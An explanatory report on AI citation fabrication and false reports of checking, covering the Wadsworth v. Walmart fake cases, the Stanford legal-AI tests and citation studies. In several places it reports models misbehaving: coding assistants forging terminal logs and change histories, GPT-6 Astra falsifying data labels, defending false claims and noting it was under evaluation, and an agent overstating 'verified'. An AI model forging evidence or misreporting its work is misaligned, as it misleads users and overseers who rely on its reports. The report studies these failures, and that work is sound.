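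*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues such failures among coding assistants. It counts 86 cases of assistants claiming, without evidence, to have done or investigated something, and 53 of forged evidence such as fake terminal logs. One assistant repeatedly insisted that it had undone an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. Another broke a program and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. The researchers collected only failures, with no total number of sessions for comparison, so the counts show that forgery happens but not how often.

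A user who doubts a model's report should therefore check it against records that the model cannot write, such as the application's own log of tool calls, if that log is stored where the model has no access. A file or log that appears in the conversation is not enough, because the model could have written it. The user should also check which tool was called. OpenAI now tests its models for a behaviour it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and a display reading "1 tool used" would presumably look the same whether the model had used a calculator or run a search.

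### The instruction that OpenAI left out

OpenAI ran the GPT-6 Astra deception tests without the standard developer prompt that all its products use. OpenAI says that prompt is designed to prevent this kind of deception. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% is therefore the rate without part of the usual application. ChatGPT users may have encountered such deception much less often.

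It also means that OpenAI treats false reports partly as something for the application to fix. A firm that builds a product on the same model doesn't benefit from that prompt unless its developers write something similar. Two products could then run the same model with the same broken search tool, and one would tell users more often than the other that it had not searched. Publishing the test results with and without the prompt would show how much of the honesty comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

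Whether a model defends false claims when questioned may need to be tested separately. Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, gave it a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo also found that at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. It did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model behaves when it does not identify the situation as a test.

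## Legal research programs: Wadsworth v. Walmart and the Stanford tests

An obvious remedy for invented cases like *Varghese* is a program that searches a database of real decisions before the model answers. Legal publishers now sell such programs, and some law firms have their own AI tools. Morgan & Morgan, one of the largest firms in the United States, introduced one in November 2024. Two months later, the tool supplied eight nonexistent cases for a court filing, although the public record doesn't show whether it could search for cases.

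### An in-house program and eight fake cases

The Wadsworth family sued Walmart and the manufacturer Jetson over a hoverboard that they say caught fire and burned down their house. On January 22, 2025, their lawyers cited nine cases in asking the federal court in Wyoming to exclude certain evidence from the trial. Lat (2025), in *Morgan and Morgan Order to Show Cause for ChatGPT Fail*, quotes the February 6 order in which Judge Kelly Rankin checked all nine. Only *United States v. Caraway* exists. The court could not find the other eight by their Westlaw numbers, and the Wyoming cases among them were not in its own filing system. Four days later the firm admitted that its "internal artificial intelligence platform" had hallucinated them, 404 Media reported in *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a 'Cautionary Tale'*.

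According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), the lawyer Rudwin Ayala drafted the motions and uploaded them to MX2.law, the firm's program. He asked it for federal case law from Wyoming, then typed "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (requests to keep evidence out of a trial). He also asked for a paragraph, with cases, arguing against any suggestion that a discarded cigarette had started the fire. Like Schwartz's prompts, these were requests for support, with no question about whether the cases existed. There is no sign that Ayala questioned the program afterwards, so the record contains fabricated citations but no false claim by MX2.law that it had checked them.

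Rankin wrote that MX2.law "appears to be an in-house database" and called Ayala's requests "search inquiries". Neither he nor Ayala's supervisor identified the model or established that the program could search anything. Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, swore that Ayala had mistakenly thought the tool "fully capable of researching and drafting briefs", and that the firm never intended lawyers to use it for filings without verifying the authorities. Verification would be sensible with or without a case database, so the declaration does not show whether MX2.law had one.

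A citation to an unpublished decision with a Westlaw number should also include the full date, which appears automatically when a lawyer copies the citation from Westlaw or Lexis. The fake citations gave only the court and the year. This suggests that the model composed them, as expected for cases that don't exist, but it doesn't show whether the program had a search function that the model ignored or that returned nothing. *Caraway* doesn't help answer that question, since it could have come from a search, the model's training or Ayala's own draft.

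The right fix depends on whether MX2.law had a case search. If it had none, the firm could have added one. If it had one that found nothing, the firm would have needed to stop the model from inventing cases when the search returned no results. The program's logs would presumably show what happened, but neither the judge nor Morgan described any.

### ChatGPT vouches for another program's inventions

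The defendants' lawyers noticed the problem before the judge did. On January 29 they filed a screenshot in which ChatGPT "located" one of the fakes, *Meyer v. City of Cheyenne*, by its Westlaw number, and told the court that at least some of the cases "can be found on ChatGPT". Rankin repeated this in his February order, and Lat, writing the next day, treated the episode as a misuse of ChatGPT. Ayala had apparently never used it. (MX2.law might have been running on one of OpenAI's models, but nobody has said so.)

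In a footnote to the sanctions order, Rankin noted that ChatGPT's replies depend on earlier messages in the conversation and that he could not tell whether the screenshot showed the whole thread. He did not think the defendants' lawyers had tried to mislead him. ChatGPT could not have found the fake case's name in Rankin's order through a web search, because he issued the order eight days after the screenshot reached the court. A search could conceivably have found the motions, which were already on file, but nothing indicates that one did.

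Craig Ball, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, then asked ChatGPT to "identify the presiding judges and summarize the holding" of each of the eight cases, according to eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT to Double Down on Fake Cases*. ChatGPT did so for every one. It warned that judges and holdings can be difficult to verify without the official documents, but wrote that its information came from "publicly available court dockets and common legal research tools".

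For *Wyoming v. U.S. Department of Energy*, ChatGPT suggested Clarence Brimmer as the most likely judge. It said the court had apparently denied parts of Wyoming's challenge and might have dismissed or sent back others, a holding vague enough to fit almost any dispute between a state and that department. Ball had typed only the year, as in the motion, but ChatGPT gave a full date, December 22, 2006. Rankin listed the missing full dates among the signs that should have alerted the other lawyers, and ChatGPT's addition removed that sign from this citation.

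As far as the published prompt shows, ChatGPT had made no earlier claim in that conversation and Ball didn't challenge it, so "double down" isn't quite the right description. His question assumed that the cases existed. The explanation for Zhang's experiments, in which models justified their own wrong answers, doesn't apply here because the user supplied the invention. Having the citation in the context was apparently enough to produce this result, whoever had put it there. Ball could have learned more by adding *Caraway*, a real case, to the list, since ChatGPT's caution about the fakes means little unless it was less cautious about a real case.

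So a second chatbot's confirmation is poor evidence that a case exists, or of which program invented it. In *Wadsworth*, the confirmation pointed to the wrong program.

There is no record of whether ChatGPT searched during Ball's test. If it did, it could have found Rankin's order, which states plainly that the cases are fake. But a retrieval system often passes the model only part of a document, and the part with the list of citations might not include that statement, which comes after the list. The eDiscovery Today page would be even worse to retrieve, because it reprints the invented summary of *Wyoming v. U.S. Department of Energy* in full. A snippet of that summary would look like a description of a real decision.

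### What the Stanford team tested

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Stanford and Yale, is the best-known test of products that do search. The team wrote 202 legal questions or adapted them from existing sets, and registered them publicly before collecting any answers so that it could not quietly drop questions the products handled well. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

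The researchers pasted the questions into three products in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles and guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval.

The Stanford researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage counts as hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. The same answer with no citation counts as incomplete, as does a refusal. To count as accurate, an answer must be correct and properly cited.

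| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | about 47% | 175 words |

The fourth column of figures is calculated by division from the others, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review of studies like this one.

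Retrieval seemed to help all three products, but much of the two Thomson Reuters products' advantage over GPT-4 may have come from answering less often. When Magesh's team looked only at questions that a system answered directly, those two products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did better than both on the questions it answered. Declining is often right for a product with a limited library, and a lawyer would rather get no answer than a false one, but buyers of a searchable database probably have a different improvement in mind.

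Another problem with the GPT-4 comparison is that the researchers told the model to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would resemble those of the legal products. Such an instruction probably discourages a model from admitting ignorance, so some of the difference between GPT-4 and the products could come from the instruction rather than its lack of a database.

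Westlaw's program appeared to run on GPT-4, so the comparison loosely resembles an experiment that keeps the model and changes the application. However, the exact version of the model in Westlaw's product and the product's hidden instructions are unknown. Answer length also affects the results, because a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, and Westlaw's answers were the longest.

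Accuracy was highest on the 22 questions with a false premise, one of which asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. This seems to conflict with Ball's result, but an absurd premise may be easier to reject than a plausible citation, and the sample is small.

### What the vendors disputed

Both companies rejected the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate. A blog post quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) accepts some of the criticism, including that the method was initially imperfect, but complains that the vendors cited unpublished internal data. An unpublished rate is hard to weigh against a study whose questions and graded answers are public.

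The dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true if every link led to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues reply that under such a definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whatever the question, and never hallucinate.

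That seems right about the advertising, but the narrow meaning is useful too. The rates in the table combine invented text with misread cases, so they can't be compared with the number of fake cases in *Mata* or *Wadsworth*. For example, the 33% rate for Westlaw's program doesn't mean that it invented a third of its cases.

Another objection is that the questions were too hard. The team says it designed them to represent real legal research, without knowing which would succeed, but it also wanted to test for errors that persist despite retrieval. The questions are not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the rates won't predict how often a given firm gets a false answer.

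The grading also involved judgment. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them. That is decent agreement for legal work of this kind, and probably enough to trust the difference between 17% and 33%, but not a difference of one or two percentage points.

According to LLRX, the researchers conceded that their tests captured only one point in time and that the products, especially Lexis+ AI, changed even during the study. The results don't apply to the second-generation version that LexisNexis released after the tests. The researchers also wrote that the products could be of considerable value as a first step in research.

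### Where a retrieval system goes wrong

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system chooses documents, extracts passages from them and gives those passages to the model. The model then writes an answer, and either the model or the application adds the citations. Magesh's examples include errors that could have entered at each of these steps.

| Product | Answer | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
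| Lexis+ AI | *Luther v. Locke* is a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten | Wilgarten is fictional, and Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion |
| Westlaw | *Robers v. U.S.* established that collateral given to a lender counts as a return of the loan money | The Supreme Court held the opposite |
| Lexis+ AI | Sleeping on state land without permission is a crime in Missouri, citing *Byrd v. State* | *Byrd* struck that law down |
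| Westlaw | *Reid v. Fargo* does not mention *The Hesper* | *Reid* expressly relied on it |
| Westlaw | A decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed *Millbrook v. U.S.* | *Millbrook* is a US Supreme Court decision, which the Nebraska court did not even cite |
| Westlaw | A paragraph in Rule 4007 of the bankruptcy rules makes certain deadlines jurisdictional | There is no such paragraph |

Lexis+ AI probably retrieved *Luther v. Locke* because the case shares a name with the fictional judge, Luther Wilgarten. No document in the database could have been the right one, so the search should ideally have returned nothing, and the choice of document is a fault in the application. In some systems the model writes the search terms, and if it did so here, it shares that fault. The model could also have detected that the decision was not by anyone called Wilgarten. Fixing either failure would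 probably have prevented the false answer.

Choosing documents is harder in law than in most fields because a passage can match the question but no longer be the law. Asked about abortion, Lexis+ AI gave a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that describes *Casey* and has not itself been overturned. Legal publishers keep records of which decisions later courts have overruled, and an application can use them to filter its results. If the application did so here and gave the model the 2022 decision, more of the blame falls on the model. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may follow its training over the documents it is given, and decades of legal writing treat *Casey* as good law.

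The *Robers* error looks like a misreading by the model, since the application had found the right case, but the application may have supplied the wrong passage. A judgment usually describes the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a passage cut from the wrong page could contain only that argument. Similarly, the court in *Byrd* described the Missouri law before striking it down, so if the application supplied only the description, the model reported its source correctly. Nobody can attribute these errors to the model or the application without seeing the passages the model received, and the products did not show those to the researchers.

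The answer about *Reid* is the closest of these to a false report of checking. Someone who states that a decision doesn't mention another case implies that they have read the whole decision. When a model has received only three paragraphs, the most it can truthfully report is that those paragraphs don't mention the case. The program may well have run the search, so a log entry showing that it retrieved *Reid* would make the false answer look better supported than it was. The application could reduce this error by telling the model which documents are incomplete. It could also search the full text for "The Hesper", which doesn't require a language model.

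A real citation attached to a false claim, as with *Millbrook*, is hard to catch because the case exists, the link opens and the name matches. Depending on the product, the model may write the citation next to the claim, or the application may add it afterwards by looking for a similar document. The user gets the same link either way. Westlaw's KeyCite service tracks how later decisions have treated a case, so its application could have caught an alleged reversal that never happened. I would therefore attribute much of this error to the application, although the model presumably wrote the sentence.

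Most of these errors concern real documents, but the bankruptcy paragraph is invented, like *Varghese*, even though the product had the actual rules in its database. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the search missed Rule 4007 and the model wrote the paragraph from memory, or the model had the rule in its context and added to it. The first would be a failure of both the search and the model, and the second would be mainly the model's.

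If Thomson Reuters kept the records, it could swap the model or supply the complete decision to find out whether the model or the application was at fault. The Stanford researchers could only type questions and read answers, and at the time Thomson Reuters had not made AI-Assisted Research generally available for research.

### Newer products

The 2024 results are now too old to describe what lawyers can buy. LLRX dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to August 2025, and the Stanford team tested neither.

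In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack. Its October 2025 report, as summarised in LLRX's review of the research, found that the legal products were accurate on 78% to 81% of questions and ChatGPT, with web search on by default, on 80%. Lawyers who answered the same questions scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on surveys of the law in many states.

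A general chatbot with search appeared to have caught up with the specialised products tested, which did not include Lexis or Westlaw. The result isn't directly comparable with the 65% that Lexis+ AI scored a year earlier, because the questions were different. LLRX argues that curated databases remain better for citations, regardless of overall accuracy. A model that draws on the open web can answer a legal question correctly but cite a law firm's blog, which a judge will not accept as authority.

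LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks with different tools. Students using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents, made up or misstated about as much as students working without AI. Those using o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial is good evidence that a retrieval product need not make a lawyer's work less reliable, but weaker evidence about retrieval itself, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in more than whether they retrieve documents.

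In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer product, apparently after August 2025. LLRX reports that the authorities were real, but the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But false quotations are among the easiest errors for an application to catch if it has the text of the cited case, because it only has to search for the quoted words.

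All of these results concern the first answer or the finished document. Magesh's team did not ask Lexis+ AI whether *Luther v. Locke* was really by Judge Wilgarten, so we can't tell from the study whether a product with a database would withdraw the claim or defend it. Retrieval may help less with a follow-up question than one would expect, because to look up "that case", the application first has to work out from the conversation which case the user means. In LexRAG, a 2025 test of legal conversations with several turns, the best retrieval system found only 33% of the relevant material, according to LLRX. If the search misses, the model has only its own earlier answer to rely on, much as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*.

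In August 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig adopted a new generation of CoCounsel that can plan, research and draft across a whole legal matter (Thomson Reuters, *Greenberg Traurig Deploys the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal*, 2026). The firm had worked with Thomson Reuters on the product for four years, so its praise is not an independent test. Greenberg Traurig (2026) says that lawyers can inspect the program's reasoning and citations. This is more useful if the displayed steps come from the application's log than if the model writes them, because the model could write "reviewed the full opinion" about a case that the program never opened.

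## Citation experiments that change the model or the instructions

The Stanford researchers could not change the model inside Westlaw's program or read its hidden instructions. Researchers who call a model directly can choose both, and several studies from 2026 varied one while keeping the other roughly fixed. None tested every model in every kind of application, but together they give some idea of how much the model and the instructions each matter.

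### Four models under five sets of instructions

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models the same 144 academic questions. Each answer had to be a paragraph with a reference list in fixed fields, such as title, authors and year. The models had no search tool, and the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

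The baseline instructions required exactly five citations. A second version also limited the citations to a range of publication years. A third required a survey of the field in three or four categories, with eight citations, and a fourth prohibited the model from claiming access to memorised training documents ("non-disclosure"). The last version combined all these requirements.

A program looked up the resulting 17,443 citations in two scholarly databases and scored each one against the closest record it found:

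$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here $t$ is the similarity of the titles, $a$ the overlap in authors' surnames, $y$ the agreement on the year and $v$ the similarity of the journal or conference, each from 0 to 1. A citation counted as existing if it scored at least 0.85, fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and unresolved if it scored in between. For example, a citation with a real title and the right year but the wrong authors and journal scores 0.75 and is unresolved.

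The table shows the share of citations that counted as existing.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Date window | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In the best result, 47.5% of citations were confirmed as real. The remaining 52.5% includes unresolved citations, some of which are also real. The researchers checked 35 unresolved citations by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. If all the unresolved citations split in those proportions, the best result would rise to about 52%.

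The date window hurt citation accuracy more than any other single demand, although at most 2.6% of the citations fell outside it. A model can satisfy "published between 2021 and 2025" by writing a year in that range, but the instruction adds nothing to what the model learned in training about which papers exist. It also rules out many of the papers the model can reproduce most reliably, which tend to be older ones that thousands of later texts cite. With the date window, Claude still wrote the required five citations, but the average number confirmed fell from about 1.9 to 0.6. A developer who tested only the format and the years would have found almost no errors.

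But all 144 windows end in 2025, so the study can't separate the effect of having a window from the effect of asking for recent work. A window of 1990 to 1995 might have been harmless. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar pattern in ten other models, which fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for influential papers. The prompt for recent advances also named a range of years (2020 to 2025), so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

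The survey instruction raised the share of citations that the program could confirm by 9.4 percentage points for Claude but lowered it by 7 for Qwen. A developer who added the instruction to two products, one built on each model, could have improved one and damaged the other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of fabrication the instruction causes in general. Even for Claude, the number of citations that the program could not confirm rose from about 3.1 to 4.2 per answer, because the survey asked for eight citations instead of five.

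The non-disclosure instruction made little difference, and for Claude and Qwen the change could easily be chance. Models left out more DOIs under it, and the program used DOIs as one way to find papers, so some of the small drop may come from the checking.

Zhao's team used one wording for each set of instructions, and another wording could give different results. The demands could come from a developer's system prompt or from a user, so a lawyer who types "only cases from the last three years" might affect a well-designed application the same way the date window affected the results here.

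### The same legal prompts on eight OpenAI models

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson kept the prompts the same and changed the model. The Princeton team collected real court filings that contained AI-generated fake citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. One prompt includes the facts about a plaintiff who can't afford court fees, a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation, and the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection." Like Schwartz's prompts, it requests only supporting cases.

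The team gave 92 such prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the number belonged to different cases.

GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations, while the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o hallucinated as few as 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the difference from GPT-4o's August 2024 version is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If each model answered each prompt once, the documents averaged about 11 citations. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document of that average length would contain roughly 0.7 fake citations. GPT-5.1's own documents probably contain more, because newer models cite more cases.

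Liu and colleagues do not report the system prompt, the temperature, or whether the models could search. The paper lists the models under names like "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", which developers use to call a model directly, so the test probably bypassed the ChatGPT application and its search tool. That would be a reasonable way to compare models, but it would make 6.57% a poor estimate of what free users saw in late 2025, because ChatGPT already searched the web by default when Vals AI tested it in July 2025.

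Newer models also cite less famous cases, which are presumably harder to remember. This can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions and still had by far the highest rate, while GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post on the same work, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that chatbots could switch to a more advanced model for high-stakes legal questions. The application would make that switch, so a developer can sometimes fix a weakness of one model without retraining.

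### How much the model matters

Naser's audit covers 69,557 citations that ten models generated without search, in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Under its main matching rule, the share of hallucinated citations ranges from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an apparent fivefold difference.

The measured rate of invented citations depends heavily on how strictly the audit matched citations to real papers. When Naser lowered the required score from 80 to 65 out of 100, the range shrank to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 fell to 22.8%. A model with web search then classified 71 of 75 citations sampled from between the two thresholds as real papers. The lower threshold therefore probably gives a better estimate of how often models invent citations. The higher one also counts copying errors, such as a slightly wrong title, that can still lead a reader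 to the right paper.

OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one, with the strict rate falling from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's did worse, with the rate rising from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Both changes are in the same direction under the looser rule, but much smaller. OpenAI's improvement differs from the Princeton result, in which GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and subjects differ, but they suggest that upgrading to the latest model may not fix a developer's problem with fake court cases.

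The instructions may have affected this comparison too. Naser's system prompt told models to cite only papers they were "confident exist" and also to list at least eight. A model that can correctly cite only five papers can't follow both instructions. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini, so some of its advantage may come from listing fewer papers than the prompt required.

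Naser also used a control prompt that told the models not to cite anything. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference, and Naser argues from this that fabrication is "prompt-induced". But the result shows that the models can follow that instruction, and a fair control would not have mentioned citations.

Declining to answer complicates the rankings further. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 is therefore the better choice for a user who wants as few fakes as possible, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to be real.

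Sonnet 4.5 often got authors wrong, though. It named a real paper with a working identifier about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did (76.6% against 77.6%), but when it did, it gave the right authors only 28.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6.

All 26 models received the same two prompts and had no web search, but the number of runs and some settings varied. The researchers asked for the missing reference in 69 published passages, an unusual set because 50 of the original references were known fabrications. For some of those 50 there may be no suitable paper, in which case declining was the right answer.

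An application can reduce fabrication without a better model or a database by running the model three times and keeping only the references that appear at least twice. In Naser's data, 88.9% of those references were real, compared with 28.6% of the references that appeared only once. This method resembles Agrawal's author question but is simpler, because the application only has to compare titles. Its main drawback is that more than a quarter of the references it discards are real.

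### What search changes

The overall hallucination rate in Naser's audit is 41.7%, lower than the rate for either recent or influential papers, probably because the total includes prompts in which the model chose from a supplied list of real papers. This hints at why retrieval can help, since it also lets the model copy from supplied sources, which is much easier than remembering them.

The Princeton team tested search more directly, but for checking citations rather than writing them. Its benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short legal texts. A thousand come from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and the team planted errors in half of them. Language models wrote the other 300, which are summaries of court rulings, and most of these summaries are wrong. The team had five models look for errors in a 390-text test set, once without tools and once as agents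 that could search CourtListener and the web.

| Model | Errors caught, no tools | Errors caught, agent | Accusations correct, no tools | Accusations correct, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 82.8% | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.9% | 57.7% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7% | 59.8% | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% | 20.2% |

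Every model caught more errors when run as an agent, but even with GPT-5, more than half of the reported errors were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 34.5% to 30.9% because the additional false alarms outweighed the additional errors it caught.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to keeping the same model and changing only the application. But besides having a search tool, the agents kept a written record of each citation's status and could take up to 30 steps, either of which might help on its own. Giving a model the record and the steps without the databases would show how much of the gain comes from search.

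The GPT-5 agent caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 97.1% of citations that paired one case's name with another case's number. The nonexistent citations were fairly easy to catch because the researchers made them by inserting implausible numbers. *Varghese* had a plausible number that led to a page within a different real case, so it is closer to the mismatched citations. The agent caught only 18.2% of wrong page references. Free databases usually lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not have helped much.

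The models differed widely when a search found nothing. CourtListener had no record of 129 genuine citations in the test. The Qwen3.5 agent labeled 65.9% of them fake, while the GPT-5 agent labeled 24.0% fake, often after searching elsewhere. Both agents had the same tools, so the difference comes from the models. A complete database would have prevented these mistakes by both agents.

For search during writing, the best evidence concerns web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that all had web search. They counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of links failed this test. (The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that nobody archived would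 also count as hallucinated.)

In these results, 4.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were hallucinated when it used ordinary search. The rate was 13.3% in Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. The model has the same name in both, so the application is a likely cause of the difference, although Google may have used different versions or settings. The agent also wrote about 113 links per question, against 16 for ordinary search. Long reports don't always have such a high rate. OpenAI's agent wrote 41 links per question, and 3.5% of them were hallucinated.

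Whether a dead link has an archived copy can also show where the link came from. A search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies links from its search results should sometimes give a dead link that has an archived copy. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had one. Four other OpenAI models with search gave roughly 109 dead links in total, none with an archived copy, which suggests the models made up those links even though they could search.

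In another part of the study, Rao and colleagues appear to have taken the links from the search tools' own records, and between 4.2% and 9.4% of those links were dead. If the records list what the search returned, the model did not invent these links, and the user would get a dead page even if the model copied the link exactly.

The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works. The share of dead links in GPT-5.1's final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended below 1%. This is good evidence that changing the application can remove most dead links, though a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

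The tool helped GPT-5-nano much less. This smaller model called it but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5.1 in the same set-up reduced that to 0.6%. Fixing the links took both the tool and a model that could act on its results.

None of these studies compares the same model's references with and without search. Comparing Rao's 3% to 13% with Naser's higher rates doesn't fill that gap, because one set of rates measures web links and the other full references, and most of the models are different.

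### Did the model say it had checked?

None of the studies measures how often models falsely claim to have checked their citations. Zhao's study came close, since its non-disclosure instruction restricted what a model could claim about its sources, but the researchers counted only the citations and did not measure whether the models obeyed.

The Princeton agents provide better material for measuring it, because their logs show every search and their written records give each citation a status such as "pending" or "verified as correct". In one run, GPT-5 looked up the Westlaw number for *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* three times without success. It then found a court document with a matching case number and date, and marked the citation as verified. The citation was genuine and the inference was sensible, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the agent had no concrete evidence for the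 Westlaw number, so "verified" overstated what it had found.

The agents' final answer is a list of suspected errors, so a citation that an agent never checked looks the same as one that passed. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 36.7% of runs. In the categories that the team reviewed, a quarter of the errors it missed were in texts where it ran out of steps before checking everything. An application could compare the log with the citations in the text and mark the ones that the agent never looked up.

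## Training a model to admit what it invented

An application can mark the citations that an agent never looked up. A developer who controls the model can also train it to admit when it doesn't know a case or hasn't checked it. Ordinary training leaves models reluctant to admit either, and knowing why helps in judging how well this approach can work.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. They argue that developers tune models to do well on similar tests, so the models learn to guess too. A version of the argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes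 hallucinations* (2026).

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess pays even if $p$ is 1%. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,k > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

An examiner who wants answers only above some confidence $t$ should therefore set the penalty at $k = t/(1-t)$. The penalty is then 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If a fake case in a brief does 99 times as much harm as a real one does good, a model should cite a case only when it is more than 99% sure the case is real.

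Kalai's team examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer of fair quality that contains hallucinations. The researchers propose that the main benchmarks state, in the instructions for each question, how confident a model should be before answering and how many points it loses for a wrong answer. They argue that a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if every other test rewarded guessing.

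In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

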